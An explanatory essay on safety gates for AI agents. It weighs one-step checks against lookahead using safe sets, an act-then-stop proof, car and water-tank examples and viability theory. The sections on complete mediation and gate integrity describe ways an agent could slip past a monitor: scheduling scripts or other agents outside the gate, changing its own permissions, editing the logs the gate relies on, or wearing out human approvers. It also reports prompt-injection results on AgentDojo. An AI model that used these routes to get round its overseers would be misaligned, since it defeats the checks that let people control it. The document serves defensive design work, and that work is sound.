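# Should a safety gate check only the requested action, or look several steps ahead?

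## What a safety gate does, and three meanings of "looking ahead"

A safety gate checks each action an AI agent requests and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. It is also called a guardrail, shield or safety filter. An agent here is a program that pursues a task over many steps. Most recent agents run on a language model and act by calling tools, such as a file system, a mail server or a database. Designers differ over how far ahead the gate must look. Some have it judge only the current request, since it will judge each later request when it arrives. Others have it predict the sequences of actions that may follow.

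Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space on a server, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a directory. A safety gate checks the command before it runs. If the directory holds temporary files, the gate lets the command run. If it holds everybody's home folders, the gate blocks it. If it's unclear whether the files matter to the user, the gate can hold the command and ask a person. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to choose between executing, asking and refusing. Much of their data came from agents working in self-hosted business applications, including a ticketing system and a store of health records. In their test set, 34% of the steps called for a question, and a gate that could only execute or refuse would have had to decide those steps without asking. (That share reflects how they assembled the data, and real agents may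 need to ask more or less often.) They also warn that a gate that interrupts too often trains its users to approve everything. Refusing an action that would have done no harm is called a false block.

The fallback is what happens when the gate blocks an action. The gate in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the agent's run immediately, and it also blocks if it hits an error or times out. *Sapien* (2026) instead returns the denial to the agent, which can then try something else. Refusing a tool call usually leaves things as they were, but a moving vehicle keeps moving after a refusal, so the gate has to replace the rejected command with another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, therefore requires a safety filter to have both workable corrective actions and a fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails.

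### Where safety gates come from

In computer security, James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the United States Air Force set out the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data or devices. Control engineers build safety filters that override dangerous commands from a pilot or an automatic controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that went into F-16 fighters in autumn 2014 and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the shield into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Guardrails for language models, such as OpenAI's Moderation API of 2022 and Meta's Llama Guard of 2023, screen the text that enters and leaves a model, and GuardAgent applied the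 idea to an agent's planned actions in 2024, according to the survey in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026).

All of these depend on complete mediation, the condition that every action with an effect passes through the gate. If an agent can also reach the mail server without going through the gate, the gate cannot stop it from sending mail.

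### The basic terms

The state, *s*, is everything about the world at one moment that affects what can happen next. An action, *a*, is something the agent asks to do, and the requested action is the one the gate is now checking. The history is the record of earlier states and actions. If the agent takes the action, the world moves to a next state, *s′*. A world model predicts *s′* from *s* and *a*. Engineers can write the model by hand, for instance as equations of motion, or train it on data. When the outcome is uncertain, the model assigns a probability to each possible next state.

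A failure state is a state the gate exists to prevent, and the failure set *F* contains all such states. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) define *F* as the states that violate a person's critical needs, such as physical injury or financial ruin. They add that an AI system often cannot observe these states directly. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone, so in practice the gate uses an estimate of *F*.

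A system can be outside *F* now and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash. Such a state, from which no sequence of actions avoids failure, is a dead end. A safe set, *S*, excludes dead ends. It is a set of non-failure states from each of which some available action keeps the system inside the set. A system that starts in *S* can therefore stay out of *F* indefinitely, provided that someone or something picks such an action each time.

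The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a check covers, with the requested action as step one. A check with a horizon of one stops at *s′*. A longer horizon requires an assumption about the later actions, called the continuation. The continuation might be that the agent carries on with its plan, that a backup controller takes over, or that nobody does anything more. Under the last assumption, the gate performs an act-then-stop check, which allows an action only if taking it and then doing nothing more is safe.

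### Memory, consequences and the agent's next moves

People use "looking ahead" for at least three properties of a gate: how much of the past it takes into account, how far it follows the consequences of the requested action, and whether it predicts what the agent will do later. A designer can choose each one separately.

Gates differ in how much history they receive. The gate in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives up to 20 of the agent's earlier steps along with the proposed tool call. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, supplies the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, but no earlier steps. Using history is different from looking ahead, though the two can be confused. A gate with a record of an agent gathering passwords has good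 grounds to block an upload to an unknown address, and it can do so without predicting any later steps. Whether history counts as part of the state depends on the definition. Ramnauth and colleagues include the whole dialogue so far, so by their definition a gate with the full state already has the history. Real gates rarely receive the full state. They get a screenshot or a shortened log, and then the missing history matters.

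An action's consequences can continue long after it and can depend on what other people do. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. To catch this, a gate has to anticipate what the child might do. It doesn't need to predict the chatbot's next message, because the advice to take a bowl, without specifying what kind, is already hazardous.

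In orbit, a gate can predict one action's consequences for years ahead without predicting any of the agent's later actions. Hobbs and colleagues work through the motion of a small spacecraft near another one that it must not approach too closely. Suppose an agent steers the small craft and requests a short burn of its thrusters. In an act-then-stop check, the gate computes where the craft will be when the burn ends and what path it will follow if the thrusters never fire again. For certain combinations of position and velocity, the craft keeps repeating an ellipse around the other spacecraft that is twice as long as it is wide. If *b* is half the width of the ellipse, the craft never comes closer than *b*, so the gate only has to compare *b* with the minimum permitted distance. Within the model, the result holds for every orbit over the following years.

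The reverse is also possible. A gate might forecast an office agent's next five tool calls but consider only each call's immediate effect on the files. It would then miss later consequences, such as a colleague opening the wrong version of a file next month.

Guardrails for language-model agents are usually divided more coarsely, into reactive and predictive ones. A reactive guardrail judges the requested action from the present state and perhaps the history, without predicting later steps. A predictive guardrail relies partly on forecasts of later states or risks. The orbital gate would count as predictive even though it contains no model of the agent, so the label "predictive" doesn't specify what a gate predicts.

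### From the text of an action to predicted sequences

A gate with the least foresight judges only the text of the requested action. The gate in *KAIJU* (2026) comes close to this, deciding from the tool's name, the parameters and the caller's identity. It still relies on some human foresight, because each tool's author declares in advance how much impact the tool can have. The deletion example shows the weakness of judging the text alone, since the command to delete a directory may read the same whether the directory holds scratch files or the only copy of the accounts.

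With the state added, the gate can tell those two cases apart, and with the history added it can also take account of earlier steps. Chen and colleagues supply the user's task, the kind of application, the trace of earlier steps and any recorded user preferences, so the gate can treat a deletion as routine for one user but check with another first. *StepGuard* (2026) likewise checks each candidate action against its context. None of these gates has to write out a prediction, but a language model that judges an action may still anticipate its consequences. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan in effect require this, because they define an unsafe action as one that would cause or materially enable a serious side effect beyond what the task needs. The range of checks therefore describes what designers require of a gate, and a capable model may work out more than that.

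Prediction becomes explicit when the gate computes *s′* and tests whether it lies in *F*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a version with probabilities. In its simplest form, the chance of harm from taking *a* in *s* is

P(harm | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × P(harm | *s′*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Each next state contributes its own likelihood multiplied by the likelihood that it is harmful, and the gate rejects the action if the total exceeds a threshold. If an action leads with probability 0.95 to a harmless state and with probability 0.05 to a certainly harmful one, the total is 0.05. A threshold for single steps does not carry over to a whole run, however. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent whose every action carries a 10% chance of harm will have come to harm with a probability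 of about 93% after 25 steps.

A gate can apply a stricter test to the same one-step prediction by checking whether *s′* lies in the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, possibly with no outflow, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller requests that the valve be opened. One second later the level is at most 97 litres, so a gate that tests only for failure in the next state would allow this. But the valve cannot close for another two seconds, by which time the level may have reached 101 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened at any level above 93 litres.

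The shield gets that figure from an analysis done before the controller starts. An algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the water, with 602 states in this example, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid failure forever. At run time, the shield only checks whether the next state is one of them, so it doesn't need to simulate three seconds of inflow for each request. The check covers one step, but it relies on an earlier analysis that looked ahead with no time limit. Any errors in that analysis also affect the shield. If the real valve admits three litres a second, the shield will keep approving requests that flood the room.

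The gates that look furthest ahead at run time predict whole sequences when the request arrives. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for complex systems, calculating a safe set beforehand may be intractable, while simulating a single recovery manoeuvre from the present state usually is not. When the surroundings change, the engineer only needs to update the simulation. Such a simulation predicts the backup controller's actions. For conversational systems, Ramnauth and colleagues suggest going further and simulating the next few turns of dialogue, with the language model or a second copy of it supplying the later replies, so that the gate predicts the agent's own choices. In their example, a user has told a support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. Advice to get some rest and come back to things tomorrow sounds kind as a single message, and the simulation is meant to show where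 the conversation goes after it. They offer this as an extension to their framework and have not yet worked it out formally.

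## The argument for checking only the requested action

Suppose an office agent requests access to read the customer database, which by itself harms nobody. The agent could later try to mail the records to a stranger, but it would have to request that too, and the gate could then check the actual message and address. Blocking the read because of a message the agent may never write would make the records no safer, and it would stop an agent that needed the data only to count last month's orders. In general, if harm requires a further action and the gate will check that action too, predicting it now adds work and errors without improving safety.

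Suppose 10 of every 1,000 such reads would lead to an attempted leak, and a forecaster catches 9 of them but wrongly blocks 5% of the other 990, or about 50 reads. If the later check stops every leak, the forecaster prevents no additional leaks. If the later check misses one leak in ten, and the two make their mistakes independently, the forecaster prevents an average of 0.9 additional leaks per 1,000 reads. Whether that is worth 50 false blocks depends on how bad a leak is.

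Waiting also gives the gate more evidence. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, describe a monitor for coding agents and observe that honest work and the first step of an attack often look alike, and that the evidence distinguishing them comes later. They therefore favour delaying an irreversible decision for as long as the delay does no harm.

The argument needs five premises:

1. The requested action does no harm by itself, now or later.
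2. Every later action passes through the gate.
3. The gate will recognise the harmful action when the agent requests it.
4. The gate can still block the action at that point, and blocking does no harm.
5. The actions that the gate allowed earlier have left the gate working.

The database example can satisfy all the premises. Reading the records leaves them in place, all mail goes through the gate, the gate can distinguish customer records from a newsletter, blocking a message harms nobody, and reading a table doesn't alter the gate. But a steering command that makes a crash unavoidable breaks premise 1, cutting power to a drone in flight breaks premise 4, and a leak spread over many innocent-looking messages can break premise 3.

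Computer-security theory offers some support. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, it can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. "Never send customer records outside the company" is a safety property. Any violation occurs at a particular step, so a monitor that recognises that step can halt the program just before it, without predicting anything.

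That reasoning holds only if the monitor can prevent the bad step. Basin et al. refine the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a gate can refuse a request to open a valve, but it cannot stop the water once the valve is open. The gate must therefore restrict which states it lets the agent enter, which suggests a stricter rule that comes with a proof.

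### The act-then-stop check

Let *S* be the set of states from which the world never enters the failure set *F* if the agent takes no further action. *S* is a safe set because the agent can always keep the system inside it by doing nothing.

When the agent requests action *a* in state *s*, the gate allows it only if

- carrying out *a* causes no failure along the way, and
- the state *s′* that results is in *S*.

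Otherwise the gate blocks the request, and nothing happens in that step. This is the act-then-stop check. If the system starts in *S* and the gate applies the rule correctly to every request, no failure ever occurs. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

*Start.* The first state is in *S*, so it isn't a failure state.

For the inductive step, suppose the system is in *S* after *n* steps. If the gate allows the next request, the rule guarantees that no failure occurs during the action and that the system ends up in *S* again. If the gate blocks the request, or the agent requests nothing, the agent does nothing for one step. Because the system was in *S*, the path it would follow under permanent inaction is free of failure. The system has moved one step along that path, so no failure has occurred and the new state is also in *S*.

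Either way, the system is in *S* after *n* + 1 steps. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

For this check, the gate needs to forecast only what the action will do and what will happen afterwards if the agent does nothing. It doesn't need to forecast the agent's plans, so if the agent has 20 possible actions, the gate can ignore all 3.2 million possible sequences of five. The orbital gate described earlier works this way, following only the path with the thrusters off.

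This check also means the designer need not assume premises 1 and 4. The gate tests premise 1 for each request, since a harmful after-effect would put *s′* outside *S*. Premise 4 follows from the induction, because the gate blocks only in states where doing nothing is safe. Premise 3 becomes the requirement that the two forecasts be correct. Premises 2 and 5 must still be assumed, and forecasting ordinary consequences cannot establish them.

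When the agent does nothing, customers, colleagues and other programs carry on, so the forecast of inaction has to include their actions. If an agent saves a half-edited price list in a shared folder and stops, a colleague may send it to a client. When the outcome is uncertain, the proof still holds if the gate requires every possible outcome to lie in *S*. It fails if the gate requires only that the outcome is probably in *S*, because small chances of failure add up over a long run.

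### The price of the check, and requests for whole sequences

The act-then-stop check blocks every action that is safe only if another action follows. In the water tank example from the previous section, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield lets the controller open the inlet valve at any level up to 93 litres, because the shield can make sure that the valve closes in time. Under the act-then-stop check, the controller can never fill the tank. It can't open the valve even when the tank is empty, because the tank would eventually overflow if nobody closed the valve and no water left.

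Office work includes many such actions. A bookkeeping agent debits one account before it credits another, and stopping in between leaves the books wrong. An agent that updates a website may have to take down the old configuration before it can put up the new one. How often the check interferes with this work depends on *F*. Even if the designer counts only lasting losses as failures, so that a minute of downtime is acceptable, the act-then-stop check treats taking down the old configuration as a failure, because the site would stay down if the agent stopped there.

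One remedy is to let the agent submit the whole sequence as a single request. "Open the valve for 20 seconds, then close it" passes the check if the tank has room for 40 litres, because the level stays below the limit throughout and the system ends in a state where inaction is safe. The agent states its next moves, and the gate doesn't have to guess them. For the proof to cover the combined request, three conditions have to hold:

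- The gate checks every intermediate state as well as the last one, since a sequence can pass through *F* and come out again.
- Something guarantees that the sequence finishes. If the agent's connection drops after "open", the plan to close the valve is worthless. A timer built into the valve solves this. In a database, a transaction does similar work by undoing the debit if the credit fails.
- The agent commits itself in advance. It may include a condition, such as "close the valve when the sensor reads 90 litres", but the gate then has to check every branch, including the one in which the sensor sticks.

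This remedy brings back some looking ahead, because the gate now predicts the effects of several actions in a row. But this prediction is easier because the agent has already fixed its later actions, and whatever runs the sequence keeps the agent from changing them.

What counts as a "single action" is partly a matter of convention, since one tool call may run a program that performs hundreds of operations. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for software-engineering agents, checks smaller units. It intercepts the individual system calls that a tool makes, which are the program's requests to the operating system, and evaluates them before they take effect. It can thus block one bad operation inside a tool run and let the harmless ones proceed. Smaller units would have a drawback under an act-then-stop rule, because the gate would have to judge half-finished jobs more often, and the rule blocks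 those.

Software can also carry out the sequence on a copy. The monitor that Hempel and colleagues built can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. If it defers a change to a file, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see. If it defers an outgoing request, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The agent keeps working, and a language model or a person decides about the held effects later, with more of the record to judge from. But if the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before it sends the request.

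Hempel and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with the monitor. The agent completed 85.1% of its harmless tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. A strict version, which immediately refused any action it couldn't clear under its written policy, stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. These are the developers' own measurements on one benchmark. They suggest that a gate can avoid many false blocks by deciding later, without getting better at prediction.

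### Actions that go on outside the gate

Premise 2, that every later action passes through the gate, is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder made it a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They require a check on every access to every object, including at times designers tend to forget, such as start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

An agent can make premise 2 false with an action that looks harmless, because it may write a script, schedule a job for the night or start a second agent, each of which can act later. Writing the script changes only one file, and whether the gate also checks what the script does when it runs depends on where the gate sits. Many gates check only the tool calls that an agent declares. Hempel and colleagues point out that complete mediation is then only an assumption about how the system is set up, since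 such a gate cannot check what a script does when the agent writes and runs it.

A designer can respond by moving the gate to a boundary that every effect has to cross. Hempel and colleagues run the agent inside a small virtual machine and put the monitor on the host computer. Whether the agent uses a tool call, a typed command or a script, the monitor receives the same file and network operations. The design assumes that the monitored channels are the only ways out, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the company supplying the language model isn't working with an attacker. The monitor also doesn't check the agent's written replies to its user, so it offers no protection against harmful advice.

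Complete mediation is laborious to verify. *Governed MCP* (2026), which places a gate in an operating system's kernel, first reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them checked. A rebuilt version of the test that lists the paths found 59, of which 43 passed through the gate, and the paper withdrew the earlier claim. The gate covers the functions and tools that the system offers to agents. Six of the unchecked paths belong to a lower-level interface and are left for a later version. Few projects publish a count like this, and without one a reader can't tell whether premise 2 holds.

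Some effects happen where the designer can't install a gate. If an agent asks another company's agent to do something, the second agent acts on the other company's machines. The same is true of a job that the agent hands to an outside service. The designer's gate can judge these effects only when the agent sends the request.

The act-then-stop check can handle some of this if the designer defines "doing nothing more" strictly. If the agent schedules a nightly job and then does nothing more, the job will still run, so the forecast of inaction has to include everything the job will do every night. That may be feasible for a short script that deletes temporary files. It usually isn't for a second agent, because the gate would have to predict that agent's plans, and the check's main advantage was that it didn't need such predictions. The gate then has to look many steps ahead or refuse the request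 to start the second agent, unless the second agent's actions also go through a gate.

### Actions that change the gate

Premise 5, that the gate still works, can fail even when every action goes through it. A change of permissions does no immediate damage, but it changes which later requests the gate will allow. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the difficulty with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara can get at the file, one must check his present permissions, whether he can change the permissions on the file, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. A gate that checks only whether a request conforms to the current rules doesn't check what such changes could later allow.

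The usual protection is to keep the rules where the agent can't reach them. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules together with a program that enforces them, fixes the rules from the user's authenticated request at the start of a task, and nothing a tool returns during the task can change them. The enforcing program also deducts quotas and uses up approvals before a tool runs, so the agent can't use one approval twice. Its developers proved some of the program's properties mathematically, but the proofs don't cover the people and programs around it. If a reviewer approves a foolish action, the program confirms that an approval exists and lets the action through.

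Logs should have the same protection as permissions. A gate that considers the agent's past actions relies on a record of them. If the agent can edit that record, it can affect the gate's later decisions without changing the gate itself. Deleting old log entries may be a routine chore, and it does no harm on its own. A monitor outside the agent's environment can avoid the problem by keeping its own record of everything that enters or leaves that environment.

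Reusing past decisions can also weaken a gate. *AgentBouncer* stores its decision on each request and reuses it for identical requests during the rest of the run. Its language model can also extend a permission from one resource to everything under a parent resource, such as from one file to a whole folder. This saves time, but each early approval reduces what the gate checks later. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of such shortcuts. The induction proof supports their advice because it requires the gate to check each request against the system's state when the request arrives. Overwriting a file may be safe while a backup exists but unsafe an hour later, after somebody has deleted the backup.

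When the gate refers doubtful cases to a person, that person is part of the gate, and the agent's earlier requests can wear them out. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions train users to approve everything. If that happens, premise 5 fails even though no software has changed.

A designer can also extend the proof to cover the gate itself. The state *s* then includes the gate's rules, records and connections, and the failure set *F* includes every state in which the gate is missing or weakened. The act-then-stop check will therefore block any action predicted to damage the gate. As a result, an agent that manages permissions will often need a person to authorise its work, which may be reasonable for that job.

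### Published rules that judge one action at a time

Several published proposals use a gate that approves or blocks one action at a time, taking long-term consequences into account. They differ in what they assume about later actions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for another AI. For each action the other AI proposes, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail would block or replace the action. The estimate would cover long-term as well as immediate harm.

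The description of the guardrail doesn't say what the estimate assumes about the agent's later actions, and that assumption affects which actions get blocked. Suppose the guardrail predicts that an agent that reads the customer database will probably try to mail the records to a stranger. If the estimate doesn't account for the guardrail also checking that message, it counts a leak that the guardrail would prevent, and the guardrail blocks the read for no benefit.

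A later paper from LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, settles this point for a related case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider a system that answers queries with probabilities. Here the action under review is the release of an answer. A person first specifies a harmful event *H*. Before releasing an answer *q*, the guardrail uses the system's own predictions to compute

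Δ = logit P(*H* | release *q*) − logit P(*H* | withhold the answer),

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer. In both terms, the rule for handling all other queries stays the same.

Because the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, it counts only the harm that the answer adds. The rule for all other queries stays fixed, so the prediction can take into account that later answers will also face the guardrail. If those later checks would stop the harm, releasing the answer adds little to the probability of *H*. The calculation thus treats the five premises as things to estimate. If the system believes that a later check may fail, the estimated harm of the present release goes up. Unlike the act-then-stop check, this rule requires the system to predict what will happen under continued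 use, including future queries.

The logarithm makes the rule strict about rare harms. If releasing an answer raises the probability of *H* from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.70, but the same one-point increase from 50% to 51% gives a Δ of only 0.04. With α at 0.5, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second. With a later check that misses one leak in ten, the database read leads to a leak with a probability of one in a thousand. If the probability without the read is one in 100,000, Δ is about 4.6 and the guardrail blocks the read. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues raise all probabilities below a small value ε to ε to avoid infinite logarithms. If ε is one in a thousand, the two probabilities become equal, Δ falls to zero and the read goes through. The choice of ε can therefore determine whether the gate tolerates a small remaining risk.

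They state two limits of the rule. First, it assumes that withholding an answer is cautious and has no effect, so an agent that acts in the world would need a conservative default action instead. Second, many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. The induction for the act-then-stop check works because each permitted action returns the system to *S*, so no loss carries over from step to step. Under this rule, an increase in risk just under α leaves the system slightly worse off, and the next increase adds to it. They suggest that the designer could divide a total risk budget among a limited number of releases. A budget of 1 split equally among 100 releases would give each 0.01, provided someone has shown that the increases simply add up.

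Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents apply the same idea to how an agent chooses its actions. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The agent does not plan towards a goal of its own. Any foresight comes from the overseer, who gives higher ratings to actions that should turn out better in the long run.

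*MONA*, a training method that draws on Christiano's proposal, rewards an agent for one step at a time and adds an approval score for how good the step seems for the future, which an evaluator gives without waiting to see what happens. David Lindner, one of the method's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward for an intermediate step is often zero, so the approval score has to represent the step's long-term effect. The method is meant to keep the agent from learning multi-step strategies that people don't understand well enough to judge. But it also keeps the agent from learning a good plan if its evaluators don't see the point of the first step.

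When an overseer rates single actions, the ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and crosses. To make it take a detour, the overseer has to rate the detour above 0.99. A gate that uses a model's safety score also has to account for the stakes. If the score reflects only how likely an action is to be fine, a 1% chance of a collapsed bridge will score the same as a 1% chance of a late delivery.

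The overseer must also assume something about what comes next. In chess, giving up a queen can be the best move if the right moves follow, and a disaster if the player then stops. An overseer who expects the right moves to follow will approve the sacrifice, and will also approve opening the valve on an empty tank. An act-then-stop check would reject both. Expecting good follow-up lets the overseer get more useful work out of the agent, but if the agent fails to close the valve, the tank overflows after an action the overseer approved.

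## When a later check comes too late: dead ends, delayed effects and unsafe stops

A later check helps only if the harm is still preventable at that point. That requires the requested action to do no harm by itself (premise 1) and the gate to still be able to block the later harmful action safely (premise 4). Either premise can be false even if the gate checks every request and never misjudges the present state.

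### A car that can no longer stop

A car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 14 m ahead, with no room to steer around it. Full braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second, so it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from speed *v*, or 10 m at its present speed. An agent drives the car in half-second steps and asks to keep the same speed for one more step.

A gate that checks only the car's next position allows this, because the car will cover 5 m and still be 9 m from the obstacle. But it will then need 10 m to stop, so it will be in a dead end. The next check will come too late to prevent the collision, however strict it is.

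Suppose the gate looks further ahead and assumes that the car brakes as hard as it can after the requested step:

| Step | Action | Speed at the end | Total distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep speed | 10 m/s | 5.0 m |
| 2 | brake | 7.5 m/s | 9.4 m |
| 3 | brake | 5 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 4 | brake | 2.5 m/s | 14.4 m |
| 5 | brake | 0 m/s | 15.0 m |

A three-step check still allows the request, since the car has covered only 12.5 m by then. A four-step check blocks it.

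When a gate blocks too late to prevent a crash, the car hits the obstacle faster the longer the gate has waited. Suppose the agent keeps asking to hold its speed, and each gate brakes continuously after it first blocks a request. The next-position gate allows two requests and blocks the third, with 4 m left, so the car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s. The three-step gate blocks the second request, with 9 m left, and the car hits at 3.2 m/s. The four-step gate blocks the first request, and the car stops 4 m short of the obstacle.

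Four steps are enough in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If the obstacle were at 14.5 m, a four-step check would allow the request and the car would crash at 2.2 m/s. The check needs five steps at 10 m/s, one for the request and four to brake to a standstill, and nine steps at 20 m/s.

A different one-step check avoids having to choose how many steps to look ahead. The gate computes where the car will be after the requested step and compares the remaining distance with the stopping distance at that speed. Here the car would cover 5 m of the available 14 m, leaving 9 m when it needs 10 m to stop, so the gate blocks the request at once. This comparison works at any speed without simulating the braking.

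*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same weakness with a robot that looks two steps ahead. The robot can avoid a vat of acid right beside it, but it cannot detect that a nearby conveyor belt leads unavoidably to another vat. Once the robot is on the belt, a gate has no safe action left to choose.

### When one step is enough

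The car example generalises. Let *S*₀ be the set of all non-failure states. For every *k* ≥ 1, let *S*ₖ be the set of non-failure states from which some action leads, without a failure on the way, to a state in *S*ₖ₋₁. From a state in *S*ₖ, the right actions can avoid failure for at least *k* steps. A gate with a horizon of *k* allows an action if the action causes no failure while it runs and the resulting state *s′* lies in *S*ₖ₋₁. With a horizon of one, the second condition only requires that *s′* is not a failure state.

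The sets can only shrink as *k* grows, because a system that can avoid failure for *k* steps can also avoid it for *k* − 1. At 10 m/s, the car needs at least 4.4 m of clear road to be in *S*₁, 7.5 m for *S*₂ and 9.4 m for *S*₃. From *S*₄ onwards it needs 10 m, because by then the car has stopped and is safe. The requested step would leave the car with 9 m, which puts it in *S*₂ but not in *S*₃, so the three-step check allows the request and the four-step check blocks it.

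Let *S*∞ be the set of states that belong to every *S*ₖ. If the agent has finitely many actions, *S*∞ is a safe set, meaning that each of its states has an action that keeps the system inside it. To see why, take a state *s* in *S*∞. For every *k*, some action leads from *s* into *S*ₖ₋₁. Since there are infinitely many values of *k* and only finitely many actions, at least one action must work for infinitely many of them. The sets are nested, so that action leads into all of them at once, and therefore into *S*∞. (A continuous range of actions, such as any braking force up to a maximum, requires some extra technical conditions.)

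*S*∞ is also the largest safe set. From any state in a safe set, the system can stay in that set for any number of steps, so the state belongs to every *S*ₖ. The dead ends are the non-failure states outside *S*∞.

A one-step check is enough if it keeps the system in a safe set. Suppose a gate allows an action if the action causes no failure on the way and *s′* lies in a set *C* that the designer has chosen. The gate avoids failure forever and always has at least one action it can allow, from every starting state in *C*, if and only if *C* is a safe set. If *C* is safe, each state in it has an action that the gate can allow, and every allowed action leads back into *C*. If *C* isn't safe, it contains either a failure state or a state from which every action fails the gate's test.

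A one-step check can be as good as unlimited lookahead, as long as it tests whether the next state is in a safe set, not just whether that state is a failure. Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank shield works this way. The safe set must also allow for uncertainty. If a wet road might limit full braking to 3 m/s every second, the car may need 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. With an obstacle 14 m ahead, it may be in a dead end before the agent requests anything.

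There are usually several safe sets, and the choice affects how often the gate intervenes. "The car is parked" describes a safe set, but a gate that tested for it would never let the car move. The act-then-stop check also uses a safe set that can be much smaller than *S*∞. A gate that tests for *S*∞ blocks only actions that cause a failure or lead to a dead end. It therefore makes no false blocks, as long as its model is right and the car will brake when it has to.

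### Viability theory and invariant sets

Mathematicians and control engineers worked out these ideas decades ago. Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory with economies and other large social systems in mind, where nobody can predict the future well enough to plan an optimal path. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) therefore looks only for paths that satisfy certain constraints at every moment, such as a population never consuming more than the available goods.

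In Aubin's account, any control is acceptable while the state is inside the permitted region and away from its boundary, so the system can keep its current one. If the current control pushes the state outwards at the boundary, the system is in a crisis, and someone must either find a control that pushes it back in or enlarge the region. If both fail, the path "dies". A gate based on a safe set likewise leaves the agent alone in the interior and intervenes at the boundary. But because an agent acts in steps, the gate has to intervene one step early. The car 14 m from the obstacle, for example, is inside the safe set with 4 m to spare, but a single half-second step at constant speed takes it out.

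Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, show when a continuously moving system can stay within a region. Under certain technical assumptions, it can do so from every starting point in the region if and only if, at every point of the region, at least one available direction of motion points inwards or along the edge. They trace the result to a theorem by Nagumo about systems without a choice of controls.

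The condition explains why checking the car's position isn't enough. The region of all states in which the car hasn't yet passed the obstacle fails the test, because at its edge the car can be touching the obstacle while still moving, and no amount of braking can stop it instantly. The region in which the remaining distance is at least *v*²/10 passes. At its edge, the remaining distance falls at the rate *v*. Under full braking, the required distance *v*²/10 falls at the rate 2*v* × 5/10, which is also *v*. The two distances therefore stay equal, and the car moves along the edge of the region until it stops.

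When a region fails the test, the largest part of it that passes is called its viability kernel. Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, report that Aubin introduced the concept at a meeting in 1985. For a safety gate, the region is everything outside the failure set, and its viability kernel is *S*∞.

Control engineers use the term "invariant set" instead. A set is positively invariant if a system never leaves it once inside, and controlled invariant if a suitable control can keep the system inside. Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999) covers uses in designing controllers and in testing how well they withstand disturbances. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, an introduction to the field, gives the central result that a controller can guarantee that a system satisfies its constraints at all times if and only if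 the state lies in a controlled invariant set.

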